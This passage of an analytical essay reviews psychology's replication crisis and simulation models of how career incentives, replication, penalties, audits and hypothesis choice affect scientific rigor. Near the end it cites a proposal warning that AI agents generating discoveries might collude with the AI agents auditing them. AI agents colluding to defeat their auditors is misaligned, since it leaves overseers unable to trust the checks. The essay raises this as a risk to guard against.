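The surveys end just as psychology's replication crisis began, and samples have grown since then. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) extracted p-values from 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. The share of significant results that only narrowly passed the threshold, with p between 0.01 and 0.05, fell from 32% before the crisis to about 26%, and it fell in every branch of psychology. In a summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results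 Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan adds that the median sample in social psychology rose from 80 to 100 people to about 250, while samples in other branches grew by 50% to 100%.

A falling share of narrow results suggests higher power, fewer false positives or both. If a lab runs one planned test of each false hypothesis, four in five of its significant results will be narrow, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. If the hypotheses are true and the tests have 80% power, only 26% will be.

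The direction of this trend is more trustworthy than the level of power it implies, so we can't conclude that psychology now has 80% power. By the same arithmetic, the earlier figure of 32% would imply power of a little over 70% before the crisis, about double the estimate from the meta-analyses. The most likely reason for the gap is that Bogdan counted nearly every p-value in the text of a results section, and many of those concern large, obvious effects rather than the article's main claim.

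Other evidence from psychology also suggests improvement. In a sample of 903 articles from 24 journals, Vankelecom and colleagues found that the share reporting a power analysis rose from 9.5% in 2015–2016 to 30% in 2020–2021. They also cite Fraley and colleagues, who judged power inadequate in six of nine major social psychology journals in 2011 but in only one in 2019.

Progress has been much slower where subjects are expensive. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between psychological traits or symptoms and measures of the brain. Among those that apparently collected new data, the median sample was 80 people. A sample of that size gives about a 43% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, an effect size that Wacker and colleagues regard as optimistic for this field, and 83% of these studies had less than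 80% power to detect it. Progress has been intermediate in research on the error-related negativity, an electrical brain signal that follows a mistake. According to *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, samples have grown steadily but are still adequate only for relatively large effects.

The brain studies also show that studies with low statistical power can still report significant results at a high rate. Despite their small samples, 96% of the 515 studies reported at least one significant association. Some null studies must have gone unpublished, but researchers can also get positive results by testing many associations in one study and by processing the same recordings in any of hundreds of defensible ways. Only 26 of the studies had a preregistration, a plan that researchers file in advance, and just 12 of those found a significant association that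 the researchers had predicted in the plan. Many of the 26 had already collected some data when the plan was filed, so even that count may be too high.

Larger samples should eventually make findings easier to replicate, but the largest recent replication project can't yet show whether they have. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant effect with the same pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

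A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The replications had a median power of 99.6%, but only if the true effects were as large as the original studies reported. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) likewise argues that earlier replication projects had less power than they aimed for, because published effects tend to be exaggerated. If the true correlation were 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 545 would detect it about 65% of the time, and an original study with the median sample of 206 only about 30% of the time. These figures are rough because they combine medians from very different studies, but they suggest that many of the failed replications could involve real effects much smaller than the published ones.

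Replication rates did not differ significantly by year of publication, but the project covered only 164 papers over ten years and could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Most of the growth in sample sizes also came near the end of that period or after it. A smaller project in sports and exercise science covered papers from 2016 to 2021. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports a success rate of 28%, though *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* notes that 56% of the 25 replications matched the original on statistical significance alone. One small project in one field is weak evidence about the rest of science, but it is a reason not to assume that other fields have improved as psychology has.

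### Looking for selection in real science

Growing samples show that a decline in rigor is not inevitable. Smaldino and McElreath never claimed it was, since they predicted a decline only if nothing counteracts the pressure. But growing samples don't show that career incentives have changed. Online recruitment has made subjects cheaper in much of psychology, and Higginson and Munafò's model predicts that cheaper subjects lead to larger samples even if journals and hiring committees don't change their behavior. The slow progress in brain research fits this explanation. However, journals and funders also began to demand power calculations at about the same time as subjects became cheaper.

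Observing selection directly would require showing that labs differ in rigor, that students inherit the difference, and that less rigorous labs leave more successors because of it. There is some evidence of inheritance. Haven, Abunijela and Hildebrand (2023), in *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, compared 211 Dutch doctoral candidates with their supervisors. After checking the data by hand and adjusting for differences between institutions, they found that the odds of a candidate's paper sharing data publicly were 4.6 times as high if the supervisor had done so. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.9 to 11.4), and data sharing is an imperfect measure of rigor because careless researchers can share data too.

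A survey by Krishna measured rigor more directly. It asked 207 psychology students and recent graduates about questionable research practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked. Students who thought their advisors endorsed such practices were more likely to admit using them, according to a summary on an LSE blog (2018). But the students reported both their own behavior and their advisors' attitudes, and those who had used the practices may have wanted to believe that their advisors would approve.

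The fullest case concerns a different trait, how readily scientists move into new fields as their careers progress. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured this using 49 million publications from 1900 to 2020. Scientists tend to resemble their advisors in this trait. Those who range widely publish fewer papers per year, and over the twentieth century they became rarer in all ten disciplines examined. A heritable trait that lowers output has thus declined, as we would expect if selection favored output. But Lin and colleagues do not show that specialists trained more successors, and the growth of knowledge and of large teams could have favored specialization without inheritance. Breadth and rigor are also different traits, and specialists may well be more careful researchers.

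Evidence that careless methods bring success is mixed. Bogdan found that psychology articles with stronger p-values now appear more often in leading journals and receive more citations, which should favor rigor. But researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish weaker p-values. Their preference for expensive and subtle topics explains about two thirds of this association, so the association is at best weak evidence that less rigorous researchers get the best jobs.

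To separate selection from a deliberate response to incentives, one would need data on the same researchers over time. If researchers respond deliberately, they should change their methods soon after the rewards change, for instance when a country adopts a new system for evaluating research. If selection works through students, a field's average sample size could change without any researcher changing methods. One could divide the change in sample size into the part due to researchers changing their methods and the part due to researchers entering and leaving the field. The second part would count as selection only if labs with smaller samples placed more students in the field and those students kept their samples small.

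The recent improvement in social psychology looks mostly like deliberate change. The median sample size more than doubled in about ten years, which is hard to explain by professors retiring, although doctoral students, who write many of the papers, turn over faster. But the improvement is little evidence of how small samples became normal, because methods can improve through a different process from the one that spread them.

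Copying makes it harder to distinguish selection from strategy. A young researcher who imitates a prominent colleague to get a job is acting strategically, but is also spreading that colleague's methods as Smaldino and McElreath describe. Asking researchers why they work as they do would help a little, since selection can act on people who sincerely believe in their methods, while strategists should know that they are cutting corners.

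## Why replication, penalties and audits may not stop the decline

Rigor collapsed in Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 simulation even when they included replication and deliberately made the conditions favorable to it. Replication is supposed to discourage careless research because a lab should lose some of what it gained from publishing a study if other labs repeat it and get a different result.

### How replication enters the model

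Each lab has a replication rate, *r*, the chance that its next study repeats a published finding instead of testing a new hypothesis. The lab picks the finding at random from the literature and tests it with its usual methods, so its detection rate and false positive rate are the same as for new hypotheses. Journals publish every replication, whatever the result.

A positive result for a new hypothesis still earns one point. A replication earns 0.5, whether it confirms the original finding or contradicts it. The lab that first published the finding gains 0.1 if the replication succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. A careful lab publishes only about eight papers in its lifetime, so one failed replication takes away more points than the lab would earn in twelve lifetimes. Smaldino and McElreath defended the size of this penalty by citing evidence that a retraction reduces citations to a researcher's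 earlier papers, and a proposal that institutions give a money-back guarantee on results. They stressed that they weren't recommending such a harsh penalty, because even excellent research sometimes fails to replicate.

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" reports one set of runs in which the replication rate was fixed at 25% or 50% of all studies and effort could evolve. Effort fell more slowly than without replication, but it reached the minimum even at 50%.

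Replication would slow the decline somewhat even if it caught no false findings. Labs get the same reward for a replication however carefully they do it, so replication reduces the relative advantage of getting more positive results. At a replication rate of 50%, and before any penalties, a lab with *e* = 1 gets 3 times the reward of a lab with *e* = 75, compared with 8.7 times without replication. But some advantage always remains, because careless labs finish more replications too. Stewart and Plotkin derived the same result for their version of the model. If labs did nothing but replicate, selection would always favor less effort, since effort would only slow them down.

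### Why the top scorers are careless

To see why such a large penalty didn't protect careful labs, Smaldino and McElreath built a simpler simulation without evolution. Half the labs had high effort (*e* = 75, *α* = 0.05) and half had low effort (*e* = 15, *α* = 0.20). The labs published for ten steps to create a literature, then devoted some share of their studies to replication for another 100 steps. With enough replication, the careful labs had the higher average score. The highest individual scores still belonged to careless labs that had either produced no false findings or not been caught.

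The table illustrates this with the model's equations in a simpler setting. Each lab exists for 100 steps and tests only new hypotheses. Outside labs with *W* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.05 replicate some share of its papers, once each. The last column gives the chance that a careless lab has the top score among ten labs drawn at random from an equal mix.

| Share of papers replicated | Average score, careful labs | Average score, careless labs | Careful labs with no failed replication | Careless labs with no failed replication | Chance that the top lab of ten is careless |
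|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 20 | 100% | 100% | over 99% |
| 2% | 0.5 | −9 | 93% | 75% | 99% |
| 5% | −11 | −52 | 83% | 49% | 94% |
| 20% | −66 | −266 | 48% | 6% | 24% |

Careful labs have more points on average than careless ones once outside labs replicate a little over 1% of papers. At 5%, the average careless lab scores very poorly, but about half of the careless labs have had no failed replication. Those labs have about 19 points each, compared with about 8 for a careful lab with no failed replication. The simulation picks ten labs at random and copies the one with the most points. The ten nearly always include at least one careless lab with no failed replication, so the low scores of the other careless labs don't affect which lab is copied.

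A heavier penalty would not help either. One failed replication already takes away more than a lab typically earns in its lifetime, so raising the penalty to 1,000 would lower average payoffs without changing which lab comes first. More replication would help. In this setting, selection turns against the careless labs once outside labs replicate about 14% of papers, roughly twelve times the share needed to put careful labs ahead on average. The exact threshold applies only to this pair of labs. In the full simulation, effort falls in small steps, and a lab that is only slightly less careful than its rivals is almost as likely to escape the penalty.

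The penalty also falls on labs that published true findings. Replicating labs have a detection rate of 0.8, so they fail to confirm a true finding one time in five. A lab that published a true finding loses 20 points on average each time someone tries to replicate it.

Other models of competition also favor risk-taking. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes labs that do either safe or risky research. The risky labs are overrepresented among both the best and the worst performers, and risk-taking spreads more often as selection concentrates on the very top labs. Taking risks may be good for science in that model, whereas the gamble in Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 model is publishing false findings and hoping that nobody checks. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites a result by Hvide, close to theirs, that competitors in winner-take-all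 contests should choose maximal risk and no effort. Evidence from real competitions is mixed. Some studies of mutual funds found that managers who were behind took more risk, while another found that the leaders did.

The argument about top scorers depends on how much more a field rewards its top researchers than the rest. Smaldino and McElreath think this difference is very large in science, with a place in the top tier worth perhaps orders of magnitude more than a respectable record. The penalty would be more effective in a field that gave researchers influence in proportion to their average success. Smaldino and colleagues used a copying rule that favored top scorers less strongly in their 2019 model, but that model has no penalties for failed replications, so it can't show whether they would work better under such a rule. Reinforcement learning usually responds to average reward, so a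 penalty could also affect an idea generator differently from a population of labs.

### Why replicating half the time catches so little

The 50% replication rate in the full simulation can't be compared directly with the 14% needed in the simpler setting. The 50% is the share of studies that are replications, while the 14% is the share of a lab's papers that other labs replicate while it still exists. In the full simulation, labs choose what to replicate from up to a million recent results, most of them from labs that closed long ago.

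If 100 careful labs spend half their studies on replication, they complete about 3,100 replications during the lifetime of a typical lab. Once the literature is full, with a million findings, that covers only about 0.3% of them. If replications take up most of the million places, there are fewer separate findings to choose from, but coverage still reaches only about 3%. At 0.3%, careless labs would outscore careful ones even on average. The luck of the top scorers may therefore be only part of the reason effort collapsed in the full simulation, and a more basic problem is that very few labs are checked in time for it to matter.

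Stewart and Plotkin's results support this reading. They analyzed average payoffs and ran simulations with a different copying rule, so their results don't depend on copying the best of ten labs. Like Smaldino and McElreath, they set the penalty at 100 and assumed a literature much larger than labs could recheck. Replication alone still failed to preserve rigor, though it could help when labs were also able to choose better hypotheses.

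Replication also becomes less reliable as a field's labs become more careless, because those same labs do the replicating. When effort is high (*e* = 75), 95% of replications of a false finding fail. At *e* = 1, only 33% fail, and the other 67% wrongly confirm the finding. Replications of true findings fail 20% of the time at every level of effort. In a careless field, a failed replication is therefore weak evidence that the original finding was false, and penalties for failed replication fall on true and false findings at fairly similar rates.

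### What the coding error hid

In another set of runs, labs started with a replication rate of 1%, and the rate could evolve. Smaldino and McElreath reported that it climbed slowly to about 8%. They explained that selection favored replication because a replication was certain to be published, but only weakly because it was worth half as much as a new finding.

The climb was an artifact of the original program, although the explanation for it was reasonable. When Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the model, they reproduced four of the paper's five figures of simulation results, including the runs with fixed replication rates and the comparison of careful and careless labs. The figure for evolving replication rates came out very differently. The original program let each lab's replication rate mutate, but always used the starting rate of 1% when the lab chose its next study, so a lab's evolved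 rate had no effect on its success. The rates drifted, and the average rose because they started just above zero and couldn't fall below zero.

With the error fixed, the replication rate rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. The payoffs explain both changes. A careful lab gets a positive result from 12.5% of its new hypotheses, so a new study earns it 0.125 points on average, while a replication always earns 0.5. Labs that replicate often therefore spread, and those that replicate carelessly spread fastest because they complete more studies. But as effort falls, more new hypotheses come out positive. Below an effort of about 4, more than half do, and a new study becomes worth more than a replication if we ignore the risk of a fine. Labs then return to new hypotheses, with even less effort than before. In longer runs, effort and the false positive rate ended up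 at the levels the original paper had reported.

The main conclusion held, but the reason for it changed. Smaldino and McElreath had thought that effort declined despite a modest rise in replication. Kohrt and colleagues found that, at first, effort declined because selection favored low-effort replications. Near the peak, almost all studies in the simulated field were replications, which might have made it look exceptionally rigorous. Rewarding replications regardless of quality creates a less severe version of the problem caused by rewarding positive results regardless of whether they are true.

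Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary review of the code would have found the error.

### How much replication and punishment real labs face

Real replication rates are far below 25% or 50%. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* (Hüffmeier and Kühner, 2024) cites estimates that replications make up about 1% of published studies in psychology and 0.1% in economics. It also reports that 73% of social psychology journals did not mention replications on their websites in 2022, and that a few discouraged them.

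Hüffmeier and Kühner propose a scheme, not yet tried, in which journals select important new findings and invite other researchers to compete to replicate them. The replications would be Registered Reports and might cover 20% of the journal's original findings. Approving plans in advance would guard against the careless replications that spread in the corrected simulation. Coverage of 20% would also exceed the 14% threshold in the simplified comparison, though that comparison assumes that one failure ruins a lab.

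In practice, the penalty for a failed replication seems far from ruinous. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, tracked citations to 228 papers before and after a failed replication. They estimated that the failure reduced citations by 14% on average, from about 24 to 21 a year, and that the reduction grew over time. The study is observational, so other criticism of the same papers may explain some of the decline. Some of the remaining citations are critical, so approving citations probably fell by more.

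If a failed replication only took away 14% of a paper's value, the penalty in the model would be 0.14 points instead of 100. The careless lab with *e* = 15 would then score more than twice as high as the careful lab, even if other labs replicated every paper. But citations to one paper are only a rough guide to the effect on a career, and a failure could also damage a researcher's reputation.

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave 281 published scientists hypothetical cases and found that they overestimated how much a failed replication would harm their reputation. Exaggerated fear could still make researchers more careful, so replication may deter those who respond deliberately to incentives. Replication would do less against selection, which depends on what actually happens to careless labs.

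### Random audits

An audit examines a lab's whole record instead of one finding at a time. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) adds audits to the 2016 model, leaving out replication and keeping the same starting values. At regular intervals, auditors pick one lab at random from those with at least 50 papers and no previous audit. The auditors know exactly how often the lab gets positive results for false hypotheses. If the lab ranks in the worst third, they close it, and a copy of a successful lab takes its place.

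Barnett and colleagues also assumed that audits make labs more careful. In the main version, the audited lab, the lab it descended from and the labs that descended from it all raise their effort by 5. They reasoned that related labs stay in touch and would worry about being audited next.

The table shows how often the simulated field avoided collapsing to the highest possible false positive rate. Each row after the first four changes one feature of the version with an audit every 75 steps.

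| Version | Runs that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| No audits | 0.2% |
| Audit every 150 steps (0.59% of papers) | 18% |
| Audit every 75 steps (1.35% of papers) | 71% |
| Audit every 50 steps (1.94% of papers) | 95% |
| Auditors never close a lab | 90% |
| Auditors close labs, but no lab raises its effort | 0.4% |
| Only the audited lab raises its effort | 5% |
| Only its parent and child labs raise their effort | 43% |
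| Labs raise their effort by 1 instead of 5 | 100% |
| Labs raise their effort by 10 | 9% |
| Labs start with *e* = 50 instead of 75 | 0% |

Closing bad labs did not help by itself, and audits worked better without closures. Barnett and colleagues suggest that removing a few poor performers leaves too many others that the system continues to reward. The low rate of closures makes this plausible. With an audit every 75 steps and one closure for every three audits, auditors close one lab about every 225 steps. Ordinary turnover replaces 225 labs in that time, still with copies of the labs that have the most papers.

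The audits work by raising effort, which new labs inherit, whereas fines only affect which labs become parents. Even small gains in effort can offset the downward drift in this model because mutation is so slow. Effort mutates about once every 100 steps, by roughly one point up or down, while an audit every 75 steps raises the effort of several related labs at once. Gains of 10 points backfired because they slowed labs down so much that less careful competitors overtook them.

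The result is less encouraging than it first appears because Barnett and colleagues assumed that audits improve research habits, and then found that improving habits helps. A trial would have to test whether real labs respond that way, and they propose starting with five to ten labs. They also acknowledge that labs might improve only if a bad report had serious consequences, even though closing labs added no benefit in the simulation.

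The audits also failed in every run that started with effort at 50. At that level the false positive rate is 7%, only slightly above the usual 5%. So the simulated audits could maintain high standards but not restore them after a small decline. Barnett and colleagues concede that real science may already be in that position and might need many more audits than they modeled.

Perfect knowledge of a lab's false positives is another strong assumption, though the results don't depend on it completely. Random errors of about 20% in the auditors' counts did no harm, because they mattered little across 50 or more papers. Lowering the minimum to 25 papers cut the success rate from 71% to 40%, partly because auditors closed good labs that had been unlucky. In a more realistic version, auditors looked for visible mistakes, such as a clinical trial reporting a different outcome from the one it planned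 to measure. A quarter of the papers with false findings contained such a mistake. Auditing one lab every 200 steps, with small gains in effort, prevented collapse in 53% of runs and reduced false positives from 30 to 12 per 100 papers. Those counts must include papers with null results, since even the most careful labs possible in this model have about 30 false findings per 100 positive ones.

Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94% of papers would add $169 to the cost of each published paper. For research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, auditing 1,824 papers would cost $15.9 million a year. These figures correspond to a month of an auditor's salary for every audited paper, but the stated assumption is one month for every ten papers, which would reduce the NIH total to about $1.6 million. Either total is small compared with the cost of the research, but neither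 includes the cost of setting up and running the system.

AI could make some of this checking take less work. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that AI agents could often reconstruct a social science paper's results from its text and data, without the original code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Repeating an analysis can expose errors and undisclosed choices, but showing that a correctly calculated result was a fluke usually requires new data.

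Cheaper checking could also support a different kind of penalty. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) imagines a market in which AI agents earn money from their discoveries, and proposes withholding part of the payment while an independent laboratory attempts a replication. Unlike a fine, this would reduce what a careless producer gains from findings that nobody has checked. It also warns that the agents generating ideas might collude with the agents auditing them.

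## What changes when labs can choose better hypotheses

In the 2016 model, all labs draw hypotheses from the same pool, so a lab's effort affects only how it tests them. Stewart and Plotkin dropped this assumption in *The natural selection of good science* (preprint 2020, published 2021). In their model, a lab that puts in more effort also picks hypotheses more likely to be true. Careful labs can then get more positive results honestly, and under some conditions this is enough to stop the decline in rigor.

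The extra effort might go into reading widely or into building a theoretical model that exposes unlikely or illogical ideas. In the preprint's equations, the chance that a chosen hypothesis is true is

P(T) = [*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1)] / *e*

A lab that makes the minimum effort (*e* = 1) chooses true hypotheses at the rate *b*₀, the same rate as choosing blindly. As effort rises, the rate approaches *b*₁. In the main example, *b*₀ is 0.01 and *b*₁ is 0.25, so the share of true hypotheses is 1% at *e* = 1, 13% at *e* = 2 and 22% at *e* = 7.

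### The revised error rates

Stewart and Plotkin also changed the formulas for the detection rate and the false positive rate:

*W* = *Ve* / [1 + *γ*(*e* − 1)]

*α* = (*V*/*θ*) · [1 + (*θ* − 1)*e*] / [1 + (*θ* − *V*)(*e* − 1)]

Here *V*, called efficacy, measures how readily a lab's techniques give positive results. At minimum effort both rates equal *V*, so a positive result is no evidence about whether the hypothesis is true. More effort makes a lab more cautious and lowers both rates. When *V* = 1, the detection rate falls toward 1/*γ* and the false positive rate toward 1/*θ*. These two limits describe how good a field's methods can be. With *θ* = 25, even the most careful lab gets a positive result for 4% of false hypotheses. With *γ* = 1, caution does not make a lab miss any true hypotheses, but with *γ* = 2 the most cautious labs miss half of them.

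A higher *V* always brings more papers, so selection pushes it to 1. Unlike a lab with *W* = 1 in the 2016 model, a lab with *V* = 1 can still tell true hypotheses from false ones if it puts in effort.

The change affects the result. Setting *θ* = *γ* = 1 almost restores the 2016 equations, with *e* − 1 in place of *e*. When Stewart and Plotkin ran that version, rigor collapsed even though labs could choose their hypotheses.

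### Three simulated fields

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100 labs with no replication. From time to time, one lab compared itself with another picked at random, and it was more likely to adopt the other's methods if the other had earned more per unit of time. They ran each of three versions 1,000 times. In the first two, the share of hypotheses that were true was fixed, at 1% and 25% respectively. In the third, labs could raise the share from 1% toward 25% through effort.

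Effort fell to its minimum in the first two versions, and labs ended up calling every hypothesis true. In the third version, effort rose, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate the methods allowed. Labs therefore stayed rigorous only when they had to work for good hypotheses, even though the hypotheses they got without working for them were equally good or slightly better.

The table suggests why. Its figures do not appear in the paper. They are calculated from the equations with *V* = 1, *θ* = 25, *γ* = 1 and the same time cost as in the 2016 model (*η* = 0.2 in the revised notation). The last column gives the false discovery rate for labs that choose their hypotheses.

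| Effort *e* | False positive rate *α* | Papers per step, 1% true | Papers per step, 25% true | Papers per step, choice through effort | False discovery rate with choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99% |
| 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.306 | 0.184 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.290 | 0.186 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.062 | 0.267 | 0.199 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.247 | 0.208 | 16% |
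| 7 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.237 | 0.210 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.208 | 0.200 | 12% |

When the share of true hypotheses is fixed, output falls at every step down the column, because effort slows a lab and removes some of its false positives but does nothing to raise output. This holds however high the fixed share is. Strong hypotheses help all labs publish more, including careless ones, and selection responds only to differences between labs.

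When labs can choose better hypotheses, output falls at first as *e* increases, then rises again until about *e* = 7. A lab that drops from *e* = 7 to *e* = 5 completes 3.5% more studies, but fewer of its hypotheses are true. For every 1,000 studies, it loses about 14 true positives and gains only about 3 false positives, because its false positive rate is already near the minimum and barely changes. Even with the extra studies, it publishes slightly less than before.

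The result complicates common advice, such as Smaldino's recommendation to change science in ways that raise the base rate of true hypotheses and lower the rate of false positives. A higher base rate won't stop rigor from declining if it reaches every lab regardless of effort, and 75% of published findings were false by the end of the second simulation. Other models also treat good theory as something the whole field shares. For example, *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* uses a single setting for how well the experiments that theory suggests overlap with real effects. Such a model can show how theory helps discovery, but not whether labs that work harder at theory will outcompete the others.

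### The careful outcome is only a local peak

A lab that makes no effort (*e* = 1) still publishes more than any other lab in the table. It produces one paper per step, nearly five times as many as a lab at *e* = 7. The careful outcome persists because a lab that becomes slightly less careful loses papers, and it gains papers only if it gives up almost all its effort.

Biologists know this problem well. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* explains that a population under selection tends to climb to a nearby fitness peak and must cross a valley of lower fitness to leave it. In the table, the valley lies between *e* = 7 and *e* = 1, and fitness is lowest near *e* = 1.7.

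Stewart and Plotkin assumed that methods change in small steps. Their mathematical analysis tests whether a strategy slightly different from the usual one can spread, and effort in the simulation changes by 1 at a time. A line of labs starting at *e* = 7 would therefore have to pass through five less careful levels, publishing less at each level than at the last, and would benefit only from the sixth step.

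The valley is shallow, however. Over 100 steps, a lab at *e* = 7 would publish about 21 papers and one at *e* = 2 about 19, while luck typically moves either number by about 4. A few lucky careless labs could plausibly lead a field across the valley, although the average of the 1,000 runs settled at high effort. The model's protection also applies only to small changes, and real researchers can make large ones. A new lab head can drop a demanding procedure entirely or copy the methods of a very different group.

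Returning to careful work is much harder. In a field where every lab is at *e* = 1, a lab that raised its effort to 2 would publish 81% less, and no higher effort would bring it even a quarter of its former output. Stewart and Plotkin prove that the careless outcome is stable whenever a new finding is rewarded at least as much as a replication. They add that, for a broad range of settings, fields reach the careful outcome from a much wider range of starting points. In the example above, any field that starts with effort above roughly 1.7 ends up there. But effort has no natural unit, so it is hard to say how wide that range is in practice.

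The extreme output at *e* = 1 is the least realistic part of the example, since no real lab could publish a positive result from every study. A careless lab would need a false positive rate above about 16% to publish more than a lab at the careful peak. If journals or funders could keep false positive rates below that level, labs would publish the most at the careful peak.

Reviewers would help more when labs can choose their hypotheses than in the 2016 model, where even perfect reviewers would have left careless labs ahead. With that choice, a careful lab (*e* = 7) makes about 0.18 true discoveries per step and a careless one (*e* = 1) makes 0.01. By the same equations, the careful lab would publish more once reviewers blocked about 82% of false findings, which is still a demanding standard.

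### What the careful outcome requires

The careful outcome exists only if the field's methods are accurate enough. Stewart and Plotkin found that, with *b*₁ = 0.25 and no replication, it requires a lowest achievable false positive rate of 8% or less. The equations behind the table give the same limit, which suggests that the settings match theirs. When methods are less accurate, a lab loses more papers by raising its effort. If the lowest rate is 8% instead of 4%, raising effort from 2 to 7 removes about six false positives per 100 false hypotheses, rather than three.

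Better theory can partly make up for a higher false positive rate. When the most careful labs could raise their share of true hypotheses to 50%, the careful outcome survived even when the lowest false positive rate was above 10%.

Theory has to be informative, which means that *b*₁ must be well above *b*₀. In the supplement Stewart and Plotkin derive how the number of true positives per study changes with effort. When *V* = 1, the rate of change is

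(*b*₁ − *γb*₀) / [1 + *γ*(*e* − 1)]²

So more effort brings more true positives only if *b*₁ is greater than *γb*₀, meaning that better hypotheses must add more true positives than the lab misses by being more cautious. With the values in the table, this condition is easy to meet because *b*₁ is 25 times *b*₀.

Meeting it isn't enough, because effort also takes time and removes false positives that would have become papers. The table assumes that caution never makes a lab miss a true effect. If *γ* is 1.5 instead of 1, so that the most cautious labs detect two thirds of true hypotheses, the peak disappears and output falls steadily as effort rises. This is a modest change, and many real tests miss more than a third of true effects. But careful labs would gain if effort also helped them detect true effects, which the model doesn't allow for.

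### How replication helps and how it can backfire

When labs could choose hypotheses, devoting even 1% of their studies to replication let them stay careful with less accurate methods or weaker theory than they would otherwise have needed. In one pair of simulations, effort collapsed without replication and rose when labs devoted 10% of their studies to it. The preprint gives the lowest false positive rate in this pair as 4%, but labs with that rate stayed rigorous without replication in the earlier simulation, so 4% is probably a misprint for a higher figure.

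Failed replications are penalized more fairly here than in the 2016 model. When *V* = 1 and *γ* = 1, replications confirm every true finding, so only labs that publish false findings are penalized. In a careful field, replications contradict about 95% of false findings. In a field where every lab makes the minimum effort, they confirm every finding, true or false, and no lab is penalized. Replication can therefore help keep a careful field from becoming careless, but it can't correct a field that is already careless if the same labs do the replicating.

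The way labs come to replicate also matters. Stewart and Plotkin considered a policy in which an outside body repeats a fixed share of studies, and found that more replication made the careful outcome easier to reach. The effect was stronger when the literature was small relative to the number of labs, because each paper was then more likely to be checked.

When labs decided for themselves how much to replicate, a lot of replication could return the field to the careless outcome. Skill at choosing hypotheses doesn't help labs replicate findings picked at random, so labs gain less from effort the more time they spend on replication.

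In the mathematical analysis, labs eventually stopped replicating, while in the simulation with hypothesis choice, the replication rate settled at around 10% and labs stayed rigorous. These results may depend on how little a replication earns. Stewart and Plotkin set its value at 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the 2016 paper. Near the careful peak, about a quarter of new studies come out positive, so a new study earns about 0.25 on average, slightly more than a replication. If a replication earned 0.5, it would be worth twice as much as a new study, and careful labs would shift toward replication. In the corrected 2016 simulation, that shift came just before effort collapsed.

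### Four rules and two weak points

Stewart and Plotkin draw four rules from their results. They advise fields to develop a robust theoretical framework and not to rely on replication alone. They add that fields have different needs, since good methods can partly make up for mediocre theory, and good theory for mediocre methods. Last, they warn that bad science is always a danger, because publishing every hypothesis with little effort is likely to be stable in every field.

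The first rule needs care because theory can raise both *b*₁ and *b*₀. A framework that lets a lab find better hypotheses by working at it raises *b*₁, which protects rigor. But once a theory is in every textbook, even careless labs can use it to avoid hopeless ideas, which raises *b*₀. Stewart and Plotkin recognize both effects, and say that theory helps partly because finding strong hypotheses takes effort. They also warn that a theoretical model whose output just repeats its assumptions is wasted effort, since it gives a lab no new way to tell strong hypotheses from weak ones.

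*The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) discusses the model alongside other responses to the 2016 paper, such as random audits, and O'Connor's work on whether selection favors cautious topics. It says the model shows that investing in theory can turn bad science into good under a wide range of conditions, and it suggests testing such interventions empirically.

That reading seems somewhat too generous, because a single trait in the model, *e*, controls both how well a lab chooses hypotheses and how strictly it tests them. If the two could evolve separately, a lab could always publish more by relaxing its tests while choosing hypotheses as well as before. Once its tests supported everything, good hypotheses would no longer bring it extra papers, so it would stop working to find them, and the equations would have no careful peak.

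Choosing hypotheses carefully and testing them properly may go together in real labs. A supervisor who insists on thinking a hypothesis through may also insist on a proper test, and students may learn both habits together. But theorists and experimenters are often different people, and some researchers who are proud of their theories are very good at finding analyses that support them.

The result also depends on how quickly false positives fall as effort rises. In the revised model the false positive rate is already 8% at *e* = 2, so further effort mostly improves the choice of hypotheses. In the 2016 model the rate falls much more slowly and reaches 5% only at *e* = 75. If labs in that model could choose hypotheses by the new formula, with the detection rate fixed at 0.8, output would still fall steadily from 0.67 papers per step at *e* = 1 to 0.15 at *e* = 75. Careless labs would win,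 because output would never recover at higher effort. The two models therefore disagree partly because they assume different relationships between effort and false positives, and nobody has measured the real one.

### If an AI tool supplies the hypotheses

If an AI system gave every lab good hypotheses without effort, the labs would resemble those in the second simulation, where strong hypotheses also took no effort and rigor collapsed. Stewart and Plotkin do not discuss AI tools, and applying their model this way goes beyond their claims.

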